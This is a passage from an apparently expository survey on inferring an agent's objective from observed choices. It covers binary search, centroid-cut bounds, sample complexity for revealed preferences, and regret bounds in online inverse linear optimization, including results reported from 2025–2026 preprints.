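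A seller of one-off items is in this position. The items arrive in an order she doesn't control. Each has a list of features u, its value to buyers is θ·u, and her price is the guess. If the item sells, its value was at least the price. A doctor prescribing an anticoagulant likewise finds out whether the dose was above or below the ideal, which can differ tenfold between patients. Neither learns by how much they missed, so they can't tell which of their guesses were mistakes.

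Any observer must make at least about d·log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. If nature cycles through d perpendicular directions, the observer faces d binary searches, and the answers in one don't help in the others. The exact lower bound of Lobel and colleagues is Ω(d·log(1/(ε√d))), where the √d comes from the size of the cube of candidates that they fit inside the unit ball.

Centroid cuts do not come close to this bound in the worst case, even though each cut removes a fixed share of the volume. Lobel and colleagues prove that an observer who always guesses the centroid can make as many as d²·log(1/(ε√d)) mistakes, up to a constant factor.

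Guessing the centroid can work poorly on cone-like sets. Suppose the candidates form a nine-dimensional pyramid of height 1 that is already narrower than ε in the eight directions of its base. Nature repeatedly asks about the height. The centroid lies a tenth of the way up, so the observer guesses that height each time, and the true value is always higher. Each answer removes about 61% of the volume but only a tenth of the height. Reducing the height to 0.001 takes 66 guesses, although halving it each time would take ten. Meanwhile the volume shrinks by a factor of more than 10²⁷, almost all of it in directions the observer already knew well enough. Nature can then ask one slanted question that cuts the remaining candidates down to a ten-dimensional pyramid, and start again.

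Lobel and colleagues solve this with a step they call cylindrification. The observer keeps a list of the directions in which the candidate set is already thin. Before each guess, it replaces the set with a simpler one that has the same projection onto the other directions and is a box in the thin ones. It then guesses the centroid of this simpler set. In the example, the pyramid becomes a box, whose centroid is halfway up, so the observer can again halve the height.

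To bound the number of mistakes, we track the volume of the shadow on the directions that are not yet thin. Whenever the simplified set is wider than ε in the direction nature asks about, the answer removes at least 1/e² of this volume, about 14%. When another direction becomes thin, the shadow loses a dimension, which can increase its volume by a factor of at most d(d + 1)²/δ, where δ is the width at which a direction counts as thin. This can happen at most d times, so there are at most about d·log(d/δ) mistakes.

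The proof needs δ to be much smaller than ε, roughly ε²/(16d³). But squaring ε only doubles its logarithm, so the final bound is O(d·log(d/ε)), within a factor of about log d of the lower bound.

Although few answers are needed, the calculation is still difficult. Finding an exact centroid is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a difficult combinatorial puzzle. Lobel and colleagues instead approximate it by averaging randomly sampled candidates, which takes a reasonable amount of time and leaves the bound on mistakes unchanged.

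Repeated inverse reinforcement learning uses similar cuts to narrow down a set of candidate rewards. Gollapudi and colleagues used centroids to bound regret, according to *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025).

### What the logarithm depends on

The dispatcher needs only 40 evenings partly because the courier answers exactly. If she goes to the wrong district by accident even once, he continues searching in the half of the interval that doesn't contain her gap, and no later answer can return him to the correct half.

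He can tolerate occasional random slips if he plans for them. If she goes to the wrong one of the two districts on a tenth of evenings, independently each time, he can ask every question nine times and follow the majority. The chance of any wrong turn in the whole search is then below 4%, and the search takes 360 evenings. In *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization*, Sakaue (2026) considers the guessing problem of Lobel and colleagues when answers are randomly flipped with a fixed probability q below one half. The smallest expected total error that an observer can guarantee over all rounds is of order √d/κ², where κ = 1 − 2q. It stays finite however long the guessing goes on, but raising q from 0.1 to 0.4 multiplies it by sixteen. This total is the sum of the sizes of the errors, so it doesn't imply that only logarithmically many of them exceed ε.

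The objective also has to stay fixed. If roadworks make the harbour less attractive halfway through the search, the early answers reflect preferences the courier no longer has, and her new gap may lie outside the interval he is still dividing.

She must also be myopic, caring only about tonight's pay. If she realises that her choices determine future bonuses, she can stay in the centre until the harbour bonus is well above her gap, and the dispatcher will record that higher bonus instead of her gap. A courier who is still learning the job causes a similar problem unintentionally, because she reacts to past bonuses as well as to tonight's.

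Logarithmic growth also requires a fixed, finite number of unknowns. Suppose the gap between harbour and centre depends on when her shift starts, and the dispatcher assumes only that similar start times have similar gaps. Describing the gap at every start time to precision ε then takes about 1/ε separate numbers. By the counting argument, the dispatcher needs at least that many answers, up to a constant factor.

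Finally, the dispatcher chose every bonus himself. If someone else had set them at random, then once he had narrowed a gap to an interval of length ε, a bonus would have fallen inside it only about once every 1/ε evenings.

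## Why unchosen observations cost more

Suppose the dispatcher leaves, and his successor wants to know the same gap between harbour and centre but has only a logbook. On each past evening, head office drew the extra harbour bonus p at random between −$100 and $100, and the log shows where the courier went. She went to the centre whenever p was below $23.70 and to the harbour whenever it was above. The successor can tell only that the gap lies between the highest p she turned down and the lowest p she accepted.

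With n evenings in the log, the bonuses are about $200/n apart on average, so the nearest one on each side of the switching point is about that far away. The error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of halving with every answer. On any evening there is one chance in 2,000 that the bonus is within ten cents above the switching point, and the same chance that it is within ten cents below. To be 95% sure that the log contains both, the successor needs about 7,400 evenings, or twenty years of records, compared with the ten evenings that binary search took.

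He learns nothing from most of those 7,400 evenings. Evening number t narrows the interval only if its bonus is closer to the switching point than every earlier bonus on the same side, which has a chance of about 2/t. This happens 17 or 18 times on average in the whole log. On the other evenings, he could have predicted her choice from the earlier entries. A choice between two districts gives an observer a full bit of information only if the observer considers both equally likely beforehand.

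A better analysis of the log wouldn't help much. If her gap were $23.80 instead of $23.70, the log would be the same unless a bonus fell between the two figures, which happens once every 2,000 evenings on average. In general, reducing the error in the objective to ε takes about 1/ε random observations, compared with about log₂(1/ε) chosen ones.

Here ε is an error in the objective. Under head office's policy, the error in the estimated gap and the rate of wrong predictions are the same up to a constant factor, because an estimate that is ten cents off leads to a wrong prediction only when p falls within those ten cents. Under other policies, predictions can be accurate even when the gap is poorly known. If head office had only ever drawn bonuses between $50 and $100, the courier would always have gone to the harbour, and the successor could predict every choice while knowing only that the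 gap is below $50.

### Hard decisions reveal the trade-off

When an agent's choice switches at a single point, about 1/ε observations guarantee a low rate of wrong predictions, however the situations are distributed. The number needed to locate the switching point accurately also depends on how often situations fall near it. Laidlaw and Russell worked out this dependence in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) for an observer who watches someone make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty.

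The main example is an emergency doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a patient who isn't having one carries a loss of c, and failing to treat a patient who is carries a loss of 1 − c. (Shifting and rescaling reduces the four losses, one for each combination of decision and truth, to the single number c.) If the test results put the chance of a heart attack at q, the expected loss is c(1 − q) from treating and (1 − c)q from not treating. The doctor therefore treats exactly when q is at least c. A doctor with c = 0.1 treats everyone whose chance is 10% or more, and considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

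The observer sees each patient's q and the doctor's decision, and wants to find c to within ε. The number of decisions needed depends on p_c, which is roughly the density of patients near the doctor's threshold. More exactly, the share of patients whose q is within ε above c must be at least p_c·ε, and likewise below. If the patients' chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c would be 1. Laidlaw and Russell prove that any c consistent with the decisions is within ε of the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

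log(2/δ) / (p_c·ε)

decisions. With p_c = 1, an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, that is 369 patients. If only a tenth as many patients are near the threshold, it is about 3,700. They also prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor when δ is small, so the count is Θ(1/(p_c·ε)).

If the hospital gets a perfect test, every patient's q is either 0 or 1, and every doctor treats those having a heart attack and sends the others home, whatever her c. No patients are near the threshold, so p_c is zero and no number of decisions reveals the trade-off. Likewise, we can learn something about how someone weighs public health against freedom of movement from their decision about a traveller with some symptoms and no test result, but not from their decision not to quarantine a traveller who is certainly healthy. Binary search works for the same reason, because it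 uses the bonuses for which the courier's choice is hardest to predict.

The formula assumes that the observer knows q for each patient and that the doctor arrives at the same figure. A doctor who doubles every chance and has c = 0.2 treats the same patients as one who estimates correctly and has c = 0.1. Laidlaw and Russell also cover a doctor who looks at only some of the evidence, such as blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows what she looks at, he can recompute q from that evidence, and the count has the same form. If he doesn't, he has to work out both what she looks at and how she weighs mistakes. Their upper bound then grows as 1/ε² and requires a further condition on how the doctor's possible rules vary with c. If the observer assumes only that her decisions are nearly optimal on average, even unlimited data may not determine c.

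Laidlaw and Russell measure the error in the estimate of c, whereas most learning theory measures errors in prediction. They do this because an observer may want to know how the doctor would decide in a different hospital, or whether her trade-off follows medical guidelines. The observer could also estimate c separately for insured and uninsured patients to check whether she holds them to the same standard.

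### Many goods, many switching points

A shopper with a linear objective has a switching point for every pair of goods, the ratio of her values w_i/w_j. Zadimoghaddam and Roth's algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on each ratio. Whenever she buys more of i than of j, the lower bound rises to that day's price ratio, p_i/p_j, unless it was already higher. The algorithm predicts her next purchase using any values that satisfy all the bounds.

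Zadimoghaddam and Roth's proof repeats the logbook argument for each pair. They mark off an interval of price ratios next to the true ratio, just wide enough that an informative purchase falls in it on a fraction ε/d² of days. After about (d²/ε)·ln(d²/ε) days, such purchases have very probably occurred for every pair. The remaining uncertainty about one pair then affects the prediction on only about ε/d² of days. Since there are about d² pairs, the predictions fail on at most about ε of days. They use ε both for this rate of wrong predictions and for the probability that the sample is misleading.

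Treating all the pairs separately is wasteful, since w₁/w₂ and w₂/w₃ determine w₁/w₃. The later bound of Balcan and colleagues replaces d² with d, and they show why the count can't fall below that. For each good j other than good 1, they write a price list on which goods 1 and j cost $1 and everything else costs $10. The shopper has $1 to spend on each list. As long as no good is worth ten times as much to her as another, she spends it on good 1 or good j, whichever she values more. Her choice on one list gives no information about her choice on any other.

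Suppose one of these lists comes up almost every day, and the rest equally split the remaining fraction 4ε of days. The observer can only guess on a list he has never seen. Until he has seen half of the rare lists, he will be wrong on at least about a fraction ε of days, and seeing half of them takes about d/(8ε) days. A seller who could choose the lists would post each rare list once and finish in d − 1 days.

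Balcan and colleagues build on work by Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz to get an upper bound close to d/ε. Among the weight vectors that explain every purchase, they pick the one under which the purchased bundles beat the next-best bundles by the widest margin. At most d of the n purchases determine this vector, so the others serve as a test that it has passed. If a vector mispredicts on more than ε of days, the probability that it explains n − d further random purchases is below (1 − ε)^(n−d). But there are many ways to pick d purchases out of n, and the observer has to allow for a chance fit in any of them, which raises the bound by a factor of log(1/ε). For ten goods, 1% wrong predictions and 95% confidence, this argument requires about 7,700 purchases.

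*Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues, 2026) removes the extra factor for any agent with a linear objective who faces randomly drawn situations and always has a single best action. If the objective has d unknown parameters and the estimate uses T observations, the probability that it mispredicts on more than a fraction ε of new situations is at most the probability of getting fewer than d heads in T tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. With ten parameters and the same targets as before, about 1,570 observations are enough. In general, 2(d + log(1/δ))/ε observations suffice.

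They also prove that every algorithm needs a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/ε observations in the worst case, so a better method can't remove the factor of 1/ε. In their simulations with 5, 10 and 20 parameters, the rate of wrong predictions fell roughly in proportion to 1/T. All of these bounds apply only to predictions and don't limit how far the estimated weights may be from the true ones.

### Why the observer must restrict the objective

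The lower bound rises with d because the response to each of the d − 1 price lists depends on a separate hidden fact about the shopper. A more complicated objective can involve more hidden facts. Zadimoghaddam and Roth attribute Beigman and Vohra's negative result to the fat-shattering dimension. This is roughly the largest number of situations in which the objectives under consideration can produce every possible pattern of responses, with a fixed margin between the alternatives. If the observer assumes only that utility is increasing and concave, this number is infinite.

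For any number of purchases the observer plans to record, there is a set of twice as many situations in which the shopper's responses are independent of each other. If these situations come up equally often, the observer will have seen at most half of them. In the rest he can only guess between two alternatives, so he is wrong at least a quarter of the time on average. Recording ten times as many purchases doesn't help, because there is always a larger set of such situations.

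Assuming that the utility function is concave doesn't help. Zadimoghaddam and Roth cite Afriat's theorem, which implies that any record of purchases that fits some utility function also fits a concave one, so the assumption excludes no records. Afriat's proof does construct a function that fits the data, but its description grows with the number of purchases, so it stores the record more than it summarizes it.

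Beigman and Vohra found that a finite number of observations is enough if the utility functions satisfy what they call a bounded-jump condition. Zadimoghaddam and Roth use a more specific restriction. They let each good's marginal value fall as the shopper gets more of it, but require that the total value be the sum of the values of the different goods and that no good's marginal value change too abruptly. They can then divide each good into k slices and compare slices of different goods as they compared whole goods. This replaces d with d(k + 2) in their bound on the number of observations. With ten slices per good, the bound rises by a factor of more than 144.

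### One buyer under both regimes

When Balcan and colleagues let the seller set the prices, he can learn one ratio of values at a time. He makes all but two goods far too expensive and gives the shopper so little money that she buys only the one she prefers of the two. Each purchase halves the range of possible ratios, as in the courier's case. If each weight has L bits, about 4L purchases determine a ratio exactly.

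*Learning the Valuations of a k-demand Agent* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2020) allows a closer comparison because it analyses the same buyer under chosen and random prices. The buyer wants at most k of d indivisible goods. Each good is worth a whole number of dollars to her, from 0 to W. She buys the k goods whose values exceed their prices by the most, or fewer if fewer than k are worth buying. She keeps any money she doesn't spend, so her purchases can reveal her values in dollars.

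A seller who chooses the prices can learn every value exactly in about

d·log W / (k·log(d/k)) + d/k

rounds, when k is small compared with d. For a buyer who wants only one of 1,000 goods, each worth up to a million dollars, this comes to about 3,000 rounds. Searching for the values one at a time would take about 20 rounds per good, or 20,000 in total.

The saving comes from a biased form of binary search. The seller first finds the value of one good, the reference, and then prices it slightly below that value. He prices every other good near the top of the range where its value might lie. If the buyer takes the reference, the goods she leaves behind can't be worth much more than their prices, and nearly all the ranges shrink a little. If she doesn't take it, the k goods she buys must be worth roughly their prices or more, and their ranges shrink a lot. The seller sets the prices so that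 he learns about the same amount either way.

Zhang and Conitzer show that both terms of the count are necessary. A counting argument like the one for the courier shows that the first is needed. For the second, suppose every good is worth 1 except one, which is worth 0. The buyer may keep taking the k cheapest goods. Each round then rules out only those k as the worthless good, so finding it takes about d/k rounds.

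If the prices instead come from a fixed distribution, Zhang and Conitzer no longer require the seller to learn the buyer's values, only to predict the buyer's purchase correctly on all but a fraction ε of new price lists. This still takes at least on the order of d/ε observations. Any set of values that fits the data will predict this well, given at most about k·ln d + ln(1/ε) times as many observations.

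Learning the values themselves from random prices would take far longer. Even with a single good, the seller would need to see one price just below its value and another just above it. If prices are spread evenly up to a million dollars, that takes on the order of a million observations, while twenty chosen prices would be enough.

In simulations with uniformly random prices, Zhang and Conitzer's predictions were wrong less than 10% of the time after 500 observations, in every combination they tried of up to 100 goods and 25 purchases. The error also varied much less with d and k than the worst-case bound suggests. They conjecture that independent prices are easier to learn from than the worst distributions. If so, that would help a seller who has old records, but only for forecasting.

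Random prices can be nearly as useful as chosen ones if the buyer's answers are fine-grained. Balcan and colleagues consider a shopper with constant elasticity of substitution, who buys some of every good she values and shifts her spending smoothly as prices change. If she can't afford all of any good, the quantities x she buys satisfy

w_j/w₁ = (p_j/p₁)·(x_j/x₁)^(1−ρ),

where ρ describes how easily she substitutes one good for another. This is an equation, whereas the linear shopper's purchases give only inequalities. Two days with different relative prices are enough to solve for ρ and all the weights, and it makes no difference who set the prices. But on days when she can afford all there is of some good, its quantity again gives only an inequality. For arbitrary distributions of prices and budgets, Balcan and colleagues therefore guarantee only O(d/ε) observations for predicting her purchases,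 even when ρ is known.

### Good predictions from a wrong objective

Fatemi and colleagues give an example in which an observer predicts well but learns little about the objective. An agent sets two dials, a₁ and a₂, each anywhere between −1 and 1, in two equally likely situations. Its objective is to maximize a₁ − a₂ in the first situation and a₁ + a₂ in the second. It therefore always sets a₁ to 1, and sets a₂ to −1 in the first situation and 1 in the second.

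An observer might conclude that the agent cares only about the first dial. This explains every choice the agent will ever make in these situations, because turning the first dial all the way up is always among the best actions under this estimate. The observer's error rate is therefore zero if a prediction counts as correct whenever the agent's action is among the best ones, even though he can't predict what the agent will do with the second dial.

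To prevent this, Fatemi and colleagues require the observed action to beat every alternative under the estimate, by a margin that increases with the difference between the observed action and the alternative. One estimate that meets this requirement is 2a₁ − 2a₂ in the first situation and 2a₁ + 4a₂ in the second. It predicts both dials perfectly, but in the second situation it wrongly makes the second dial count twice as much as the first, when they matter equally to the agent. More observations of the same two situations can't correct this. If someone linked the dials in that situation so that raising the second by one lowered the first by 1.5, the agent would leave the second dial down, but the observer would expect the agent to raise it.

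A related problem arises when several actions are equally good. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) consider a learner who is shown one correct answer to each of a set of questions and then has to answer new ones. A mathematical problem may have millions of acceptable written solutions, but the learner needs to produce only one. The objective is an unknown reward function that scores answers between 0 and 1, and the learner knows a finite set R of candidates for it. Joshi and colleagues were thinking of language models trained on expert answers, but the result covers any learner of this kind.

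Here too, finding a reward that fits the data isn't enough, because a reward function that counts every answer as correct fits every demonstration. A learner who relied on it could answer anything. Fitting the demonstrator's habits by maximum likelihood, the usual statistical method, can also fail, because there may be too many ways to choose among correct answers. If the demonstrator always answers optimally, a different method from Joshi and colleagues needs about log|R|/ε demonstrations, where |R| is the number of candidate rewards. This number doesn't depend on how many answers are possible. If the demonstrator is imperfect, the dependence on ε moves from 1/ε towards 1/ε².

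This count grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A scoring model with N parameters of 32 bits each has at most 2^(32N) versions, so log₂|R| is at most 32N. This logarithm measures how much there is to learn, much as d·L does for the shopper's weights. The count is also proportional to 1/ε, so reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% takes ten times as many demonstrations.

In this result, ε is how far the learner's average reward falls below the demonstrator's. It does not measure error in the reward function or the rate of wrong predictions. A learner can answer every question correctly without ever giving the demonstrator's answer.

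## Recommending as well as the agent chooses, round after round

The medical resident who learns by watching a physician also needs only to choose well, but his patients may not be random draws from a fixed distribution, because a new drug or a flu season can suddenly change the menus of options. Online inverse linear optimization formalizes his problem. It assumes nothing about where the menus come from and allows an adversary to choose them.

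In each round, the resident recommends a treatment x̂_t and then sees the physician's pick x_t. The regret R_T is the total amount by which his recommendations score below her picks under her weights w. Since w and all the treatments lie within distance 1 of the origin, each recommendation adds at most 2 to the regret, so R_T is at most 2T. Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021) studied the same problem in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, with navigation apps and recommendation systems in mind, and called it contextual recommendation.

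The resident has to keep learning even after he has a good estimate of w. If he stops at an estimate within ε of w, he loses at most 2ε per patient. But an adversary who knows the estimate can make him lose almost that much every time, by offering two opposite treatments that score almost equally under the estimate, with the worse one slightly ahead. With ε = 0.001, he would lose about 2,000 in total over a million such patients.

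Low regret doesn't show that the estimate is good. If the adversary repeats one menu forever, the resident can copy the physician's first pick and lose nothing after that, but he learns nothing more about her weights.

### Why the total loss can stay finite

With only two attributes, a simple rule keeps the total loss below a fixed limit, however many patients there are. Suppose neither weight is negative and w has length 1, so w is an arrow pointing somewhere into a quarter circle. Under the rule, the resident always recommends the treatment best for the arrow in the middle of the remaining arc.

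When the physician picks a different treatment, her arrow ranks the two treatments one way and his ranks them the other way, or at best equal. Somewhere between the two arrows, or exactly at his, is an arrow that is indifferent between the treatments. He can discard everything on his side of it, which is at least half of the arc. The mistake costs at most twice the angle between w and the indifferent arrow, so it costs no more than the length of the arc before the cut. The arc starts out π/2 long and at least halves with every mistake. The total loss is therefore at most

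π/2 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = π.

The resident may still make mistakes forever, because the adversary can keep offering pairs of treatments whose comparison splits the remaining arc, as the dispatcher did with his bonuses. But each such pair halves the amount the resident can still lose.

This argument fails with three or more attributes. A cut through the middle of the candidates still removes a large share of their volume, but it may leave them almost as far apart as before, just as a long, thin strip cut lengthwise stays long. Researchers did not show until 2026 that the total loss can stay below a reasonable limit in this case too.

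Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose a separate coin toss sets each of the d weights to either 1/√d or −1/√d. The adversary offers patient i two treatments that differ only in attribute i, one scoring 1 and the other −1. Earlier patients reveal nothing about this weight, so the resident is wrong half the time, and he loses 2/√d with each mistake. After d patients he has lost √d on average, whatever method he uses. Sakaue and colleagues introduced this construction. They and Dewasurendra state the lower bound as Ω(d) because they scale the problem differently. In Dewasurendra's version, for example, each weight can be as large as 1, so w can have length √d. Rescaling w to length 1 gives Ω(√d).

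### Each mistake as a cut

A proper learner settles on an estimate ŵ_t before seeing the menu, and then recommends whichever treatment is best under that estimate. An improper learner may let the recommendation depend on the menu in any way at all. When a proper learner makes a mistake, let z_t = x_t − x̂_t be the difference between the physician's pick and the recommendation. Her pick is best under w and the recommendation is best under ŵ_t, so

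w·z_t ≥ 0 ≥ ŵ_t·z_t.

Subtracting gives (w − ŵ_t)·z_t ≥ 0, so w lies either on the plane through ŵ_t perpendicular to z_t or on the side z_t points toward. The loss w·z_t is at most (w − ŵ_t)·z_t, which is the length of z_t times the distance from w to this plane. Since z_t has length at most 2, the loss is at most twice that distance.

The resident can therefore ignore treatments and play a simpler game. In each round he names a point, and the adversary answers with a plane through that point and tells him which side w is on. His loss is the distance from w to the plane. If his total loss in this game stays below some number, his regret stays below twice that number.

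The game resembles the guessing problem of Lobel and colleagues, in which a seller prices one-off items. But the seller sees an item's features before naming a price, so she knows the direction of the cut and chooses only its position. The resident commits to a point first, and the direction of the cut then depends on the menu and on what he recommends. So he needs a point that works reasonably well against cuts from every direction.

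### From the square root to the logarithm

The simplest strategy is to shift the estimate a little towards whatever the physician preferred:

ŵ_{t+1} = ŵ_t + η·z_t,

where η is a small step size. The squared distance to w then changes as follows:

|ŵ_{t+1} − w|² = |ŵ_t − w|² − 2η(w − ŵ_t)·z_t + η²|z_t|².

The middle term reduces the squared distance by at least 2η times the round's loss. The last term adds at most 4η², because the update can overshoot. If the first estimate is zero, the squared distance starts at 1 or less, and it is never negative. Summing over all T rounds therefore gives 2ηR_T ≤ 1 + 4η²T. Setting η = 1/(2√T) gives R_T ≤ 2√T, so after a million patients the resident's total loss is at most 2,000.

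Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider obtained the √T rate in 2017 with standard online learning methods of this kind. No method can beat that rate for online linear optimization in general. Sakaue and colleagues point out that the resident has an advantage because he sees the best action every time. If he saw only a noisy score for his own recommendation, he would lose at least on the order of d√T in the worst case.

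The resident can make fuller use of the physician's picks by keeping track of all the weight vectors they haven't ruled out. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel did this with cones of candidates, took a central direction as the estimate, and reduced the regret to O(d⁴ log T). Gollapudi and colleagues reduced it to O(d log T) with centroids. They enlarge the set of remaining candidates by adding every point within 1/T of it, then take the centroid of the larger set.

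Without a margin, a set of candidates can keep losing volume while w stays far from its centroid, as in the thin pyramid whose height shrank by only a tenth per answer. A margin of 1/T turns a pyramid much thinner than 1/T into nearly a rod, whose centroid is halfway along it. The margin also ensures that the region always contains a ball of radius 1/T around w. Since the region starts as a ball of radius slightly over 1, its volume can shrink by a factor of at most about T^d.

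The regret bound then follows from counting two kinds of rounds:

1. If the region is wide compared with 1/T in the direction of the cut, the cut removes a fixed share of its volume. By Grünbaum's theorem, an exact centroid cut would remove at least 37%. The margin shifts the effective cut by 1/T, which makes little difference to a wide region. This can happen at most about d log T times, and each such round costs at most a constant.
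2. If the region is narrow in that direction, w is within about d/T of the plane. Even T such rounds cost only about d in total.

The sum is O(d log T). With ten attributes and a million patients, the volume can shrink by a factor of 10⁶⁰, which allows about 300 cuts that each remove 37% of the remaining volume.

The centroids are slow to compute. The region can have as many faces as there have been mistakes, and Sakaue and colleagues estimate that a round takes at least on the order of d⁵T³ operations. With the same ten attributes and million patients, that is 10²³ operations per patient. In 2025 they achieved the same O(d log T) bound without storing a region, using an online Newton step. Their method keeps only the estimate and a d × d matrix H, which records how often past corrections have pointed in each direction. The more often they have pointed in a direction, the less the estimate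 moves along it. Apart from finding the best treatment on the menu, each round takes about d² operations, plus a step that returns the estimate to the allowed set, which takes about d³ operations when that set is a ball.

All these bounds grow with T. Gollapudi and colleagues also proved a finite bound, meaning one that doesn't grow with T, but it is exponential in d log d. With the constants set to 1, it is ten billion for ten attributes, and d log T is smaller than that unless T has more than 400 million digits. Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, found a finite bound of order d log d for M-convex menus. In these menus, suitable exchanges can turn any option into any other. One example is the menu of all the ways to choose five items from a list. They described finding a finite bound for general menus that is polynomial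 in d as an important open problem.

### One vote for all sizes of mistake

Dewasurendra solved that problem with a voting method in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (August 2026). The resident begins with a long list of candidate weight vectors, dense enough that one of them is close to w. He turns each candidate into a test, which a treatment passes if its score under the candidate's weights is within a certain tolerance of the best score on the menu. Each test has a voting weight, and he recommends the treatment that passes tests with the greatest total voting weight.

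Once he sees the physician's pick, he updates the weights of the tests:

- A test that rejected her pick drops out.
- A test that accepted her pick but rejected his recommendation doubles its weight.
- Every other test keeps its weight.

The total weight never rises. His recommendation had at least as much support as her pick, so the tests that accepted only his recommendation, which are dropped, weigh at least as much as the tests that accepted only hers, whose weights double. The test based on the candidate nearest to w is never dropped, because her pick is nearly best under that candidate too. Its weight doubles whenever his recommendation falls short by more than twice the tolerance. Since its weight can't exceed the total, this happens at most log₂ N times, where N is the number of candidates.

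With a single tolerance ε, this isn't enough. All the smaller shortfalls together can still add up to 2εT, so ε has to be about 1/T, and log₂ N is then about d log T. Dewasurendra therefore puts tests of every tolerance, each half the previous one, into the same vote. If L is the largest possible shortfall, the number of recommendations that cost more than L/2^j is at most about d·j. Each halving of the shortfall allows about d more mistakes, but they cost half as much. The total is therefore of order

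d·(1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …) = 2d.

A separate vote for each tolerance wouldn't work, because the votes could recommend different treatments and the resident can give only one recommendation.

The proof also implies that, with ten attributes and finite menus, the resident makes at most 146 recommendations that fall short by more than 0.001, however many patients he sees. For a general threshold ε, this bound grows only with log(1/ε), as it does for an observer who chooses the questions. But the resident can't tell when he has made his last such mistake, because the adversary can wait years before presenting a menu that causes another.

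The method is impractical except in special cases, such as when the objective has only one unknown parameter, because the number of tests is T to a power proportional to d. It is also improper, meaning that it can recommend a treatment that no positive weights for benefit and mildness would justify. Suppose only two tests remain in the vote, one for a physician who values only benefit and one for a physician who values only mildness, and both tolerate a shortfall of 0.5. The menu has three treatments, with benefit and mildness scores of (0.8, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.38, 0.38). Each test accepts its physician's favourite and the third treatment, which falls short by 0.42, so the third treatment wins the vote. But no physician with positive weights would pick it.

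### A budget that never runs out

Cai and colleagues found a proper and fast method with O(d) regret a month later. It is close to the online Newton step, with a different rule for updating the matrix H. Let v_t be the unit vector in the direction of z_t, and let

s_t² = v_t·H_t⁻¹v_t,

which is small if earlier corrections have already covered that direction. The estimate starts at zero and H at the identity matrix. After each mistake, the updates are

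H_{t+1} = H_t + (τ/s_t)·v_t v_tᵀ and ŵ_{t+1} = ŵ_t + α·H_{t+1}⁻¹v_t,

where α and τ are constants. The new element is the division by s_t. It gives a correction more weight in H if the direction is already familiar.

The proof measures the distance D_t between the estimate and w in units that depend on H_t, so that a gap in a familiar direction counts for more. Let r_t be the distance from w to the plane of the cut. Moving the estimate reduces D_t² by 2αr_t, apart from an overshoot of at most α²s_t². Updating H increases D_t², because the same gap now counts for more. This increase is (τ/s_t)·r_t². Since r_t is at most D_t·s_t, the increase is at most τD_t·r_t, and if τD_t ≤ α, it takes back no more than half of the progress. Thus

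D²_{t+1} ≤ D_t² − αr_t + α²s_t².

Adding up the rounds shows that the total loss in the game is finite if the sum of all the s_t² is finite.

With the ordinary Newton update, that sum can grow without limit. In one dimension, H is a single number h, and s_t² is 1/h. If every correction adds 1 to h, the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to about 14 after a million corrections. In d dimensions, the usual proof bounds the sum by the logarithm of the determinant of H. If h₁, …, h_d are the factors by which H stretches space along its d perpendicular axes, the logarithm is ln h₁ + … + ln h_d. It has no upper limit and is the source of the log T in the earlier bound.

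Under the new rule with τ = 1, a correction adds √h to h. The square root of h then grows by about 1/2 each time, the terms shrink like 1/t², and their sum never exceeds 4. For the general case, Cai and colleagues replace the log-determinant with

tr(H^(−1/2)) = 1/√h₁ + … + 1/√h_d.

This quantity starts at d, can't fall below zero, and drops by at least τs_t²/4 with every correction. The sum of the s_t² is therefore at most 4d/τ, no matter how many patients there are. With τ = 1/(6d) and α = 1/(2√3·d), the regret is at most 12√3·d, or about 21d. Each round takes about d² operations, plus one search for the best treatment on the menu.

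Cai and colleagues report that Cogentic, an AI system that runs on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, obtained the main result with no help beyond the initial prompt. They then verified the proof and added further applications. Their paper and the others that removed the logarithm are preprints released between August and October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check them.

### Down to the square root of d

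Within weeks, Sakaue closed the gap between O(d) and the lower bound of √d, proving a bound of order √d in September 2026 for a randomised, improper method. The method uses the idea of combining different sizes of mistake, but represents comparisons between treatments by large matrices instead of a list of candidate objectives. The resident chooses a probability distribution that, according to the current matrices, no treatment on the menu beats on average, and draws his recommendation from it.

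The improvement comes from the large mistakes. The vote can make about d mistakes even on its coarsest tests. With the matrices, the number of mistakes of size 2^−k is only about 4^k, ignoring logarithms, as long as 4^k is below d. Together these mistakes add about 2^k to the total, which grows until 2^k is about √d. Beyond that point, the number of mistakes hardly rises while their size keeps halving, so mistakes of size around 1/√d contribute the most, about √d. But the matrices become enormous, and Sakaue left open whether a method with polynomial running time could do as well.

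Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, answered yes in October, with a proper method that uses no randomness. They start from the method of Cai and colleagues, in which every update to H is permanent. Each update inflates the distance D_t, so the updates have to be small, which increases the regret by a factor of √d. Simply making them heavier would stop the estimate from moving. If each update had weight 1/(8s_t²) and the adversary always gave the same direction, H would grow by an eighth per round in that direction and the steps would shrink accordingly. With 100 attributes and the step size that Gupta and colleagues use, the estimate could move at most 0.3 in total. If w were at distance 1 from the starting estimate, the resident would lose at least 0.7 in every round.

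Their solution is to use the heavy updates but cancel each one when the estimate has moved far enough past the point where they made it. Suppose the gap between the estimate and w along v_t is a when they make an update of weight γ, and b when they cancel it. Making the update adds γa² to the squared distance, and cancelling it takes off γb². If the estimate has moved by Δ in between, then b = a − Δ, and the net cost is

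γ(a² − b²) = γΔ(2a − Δ).

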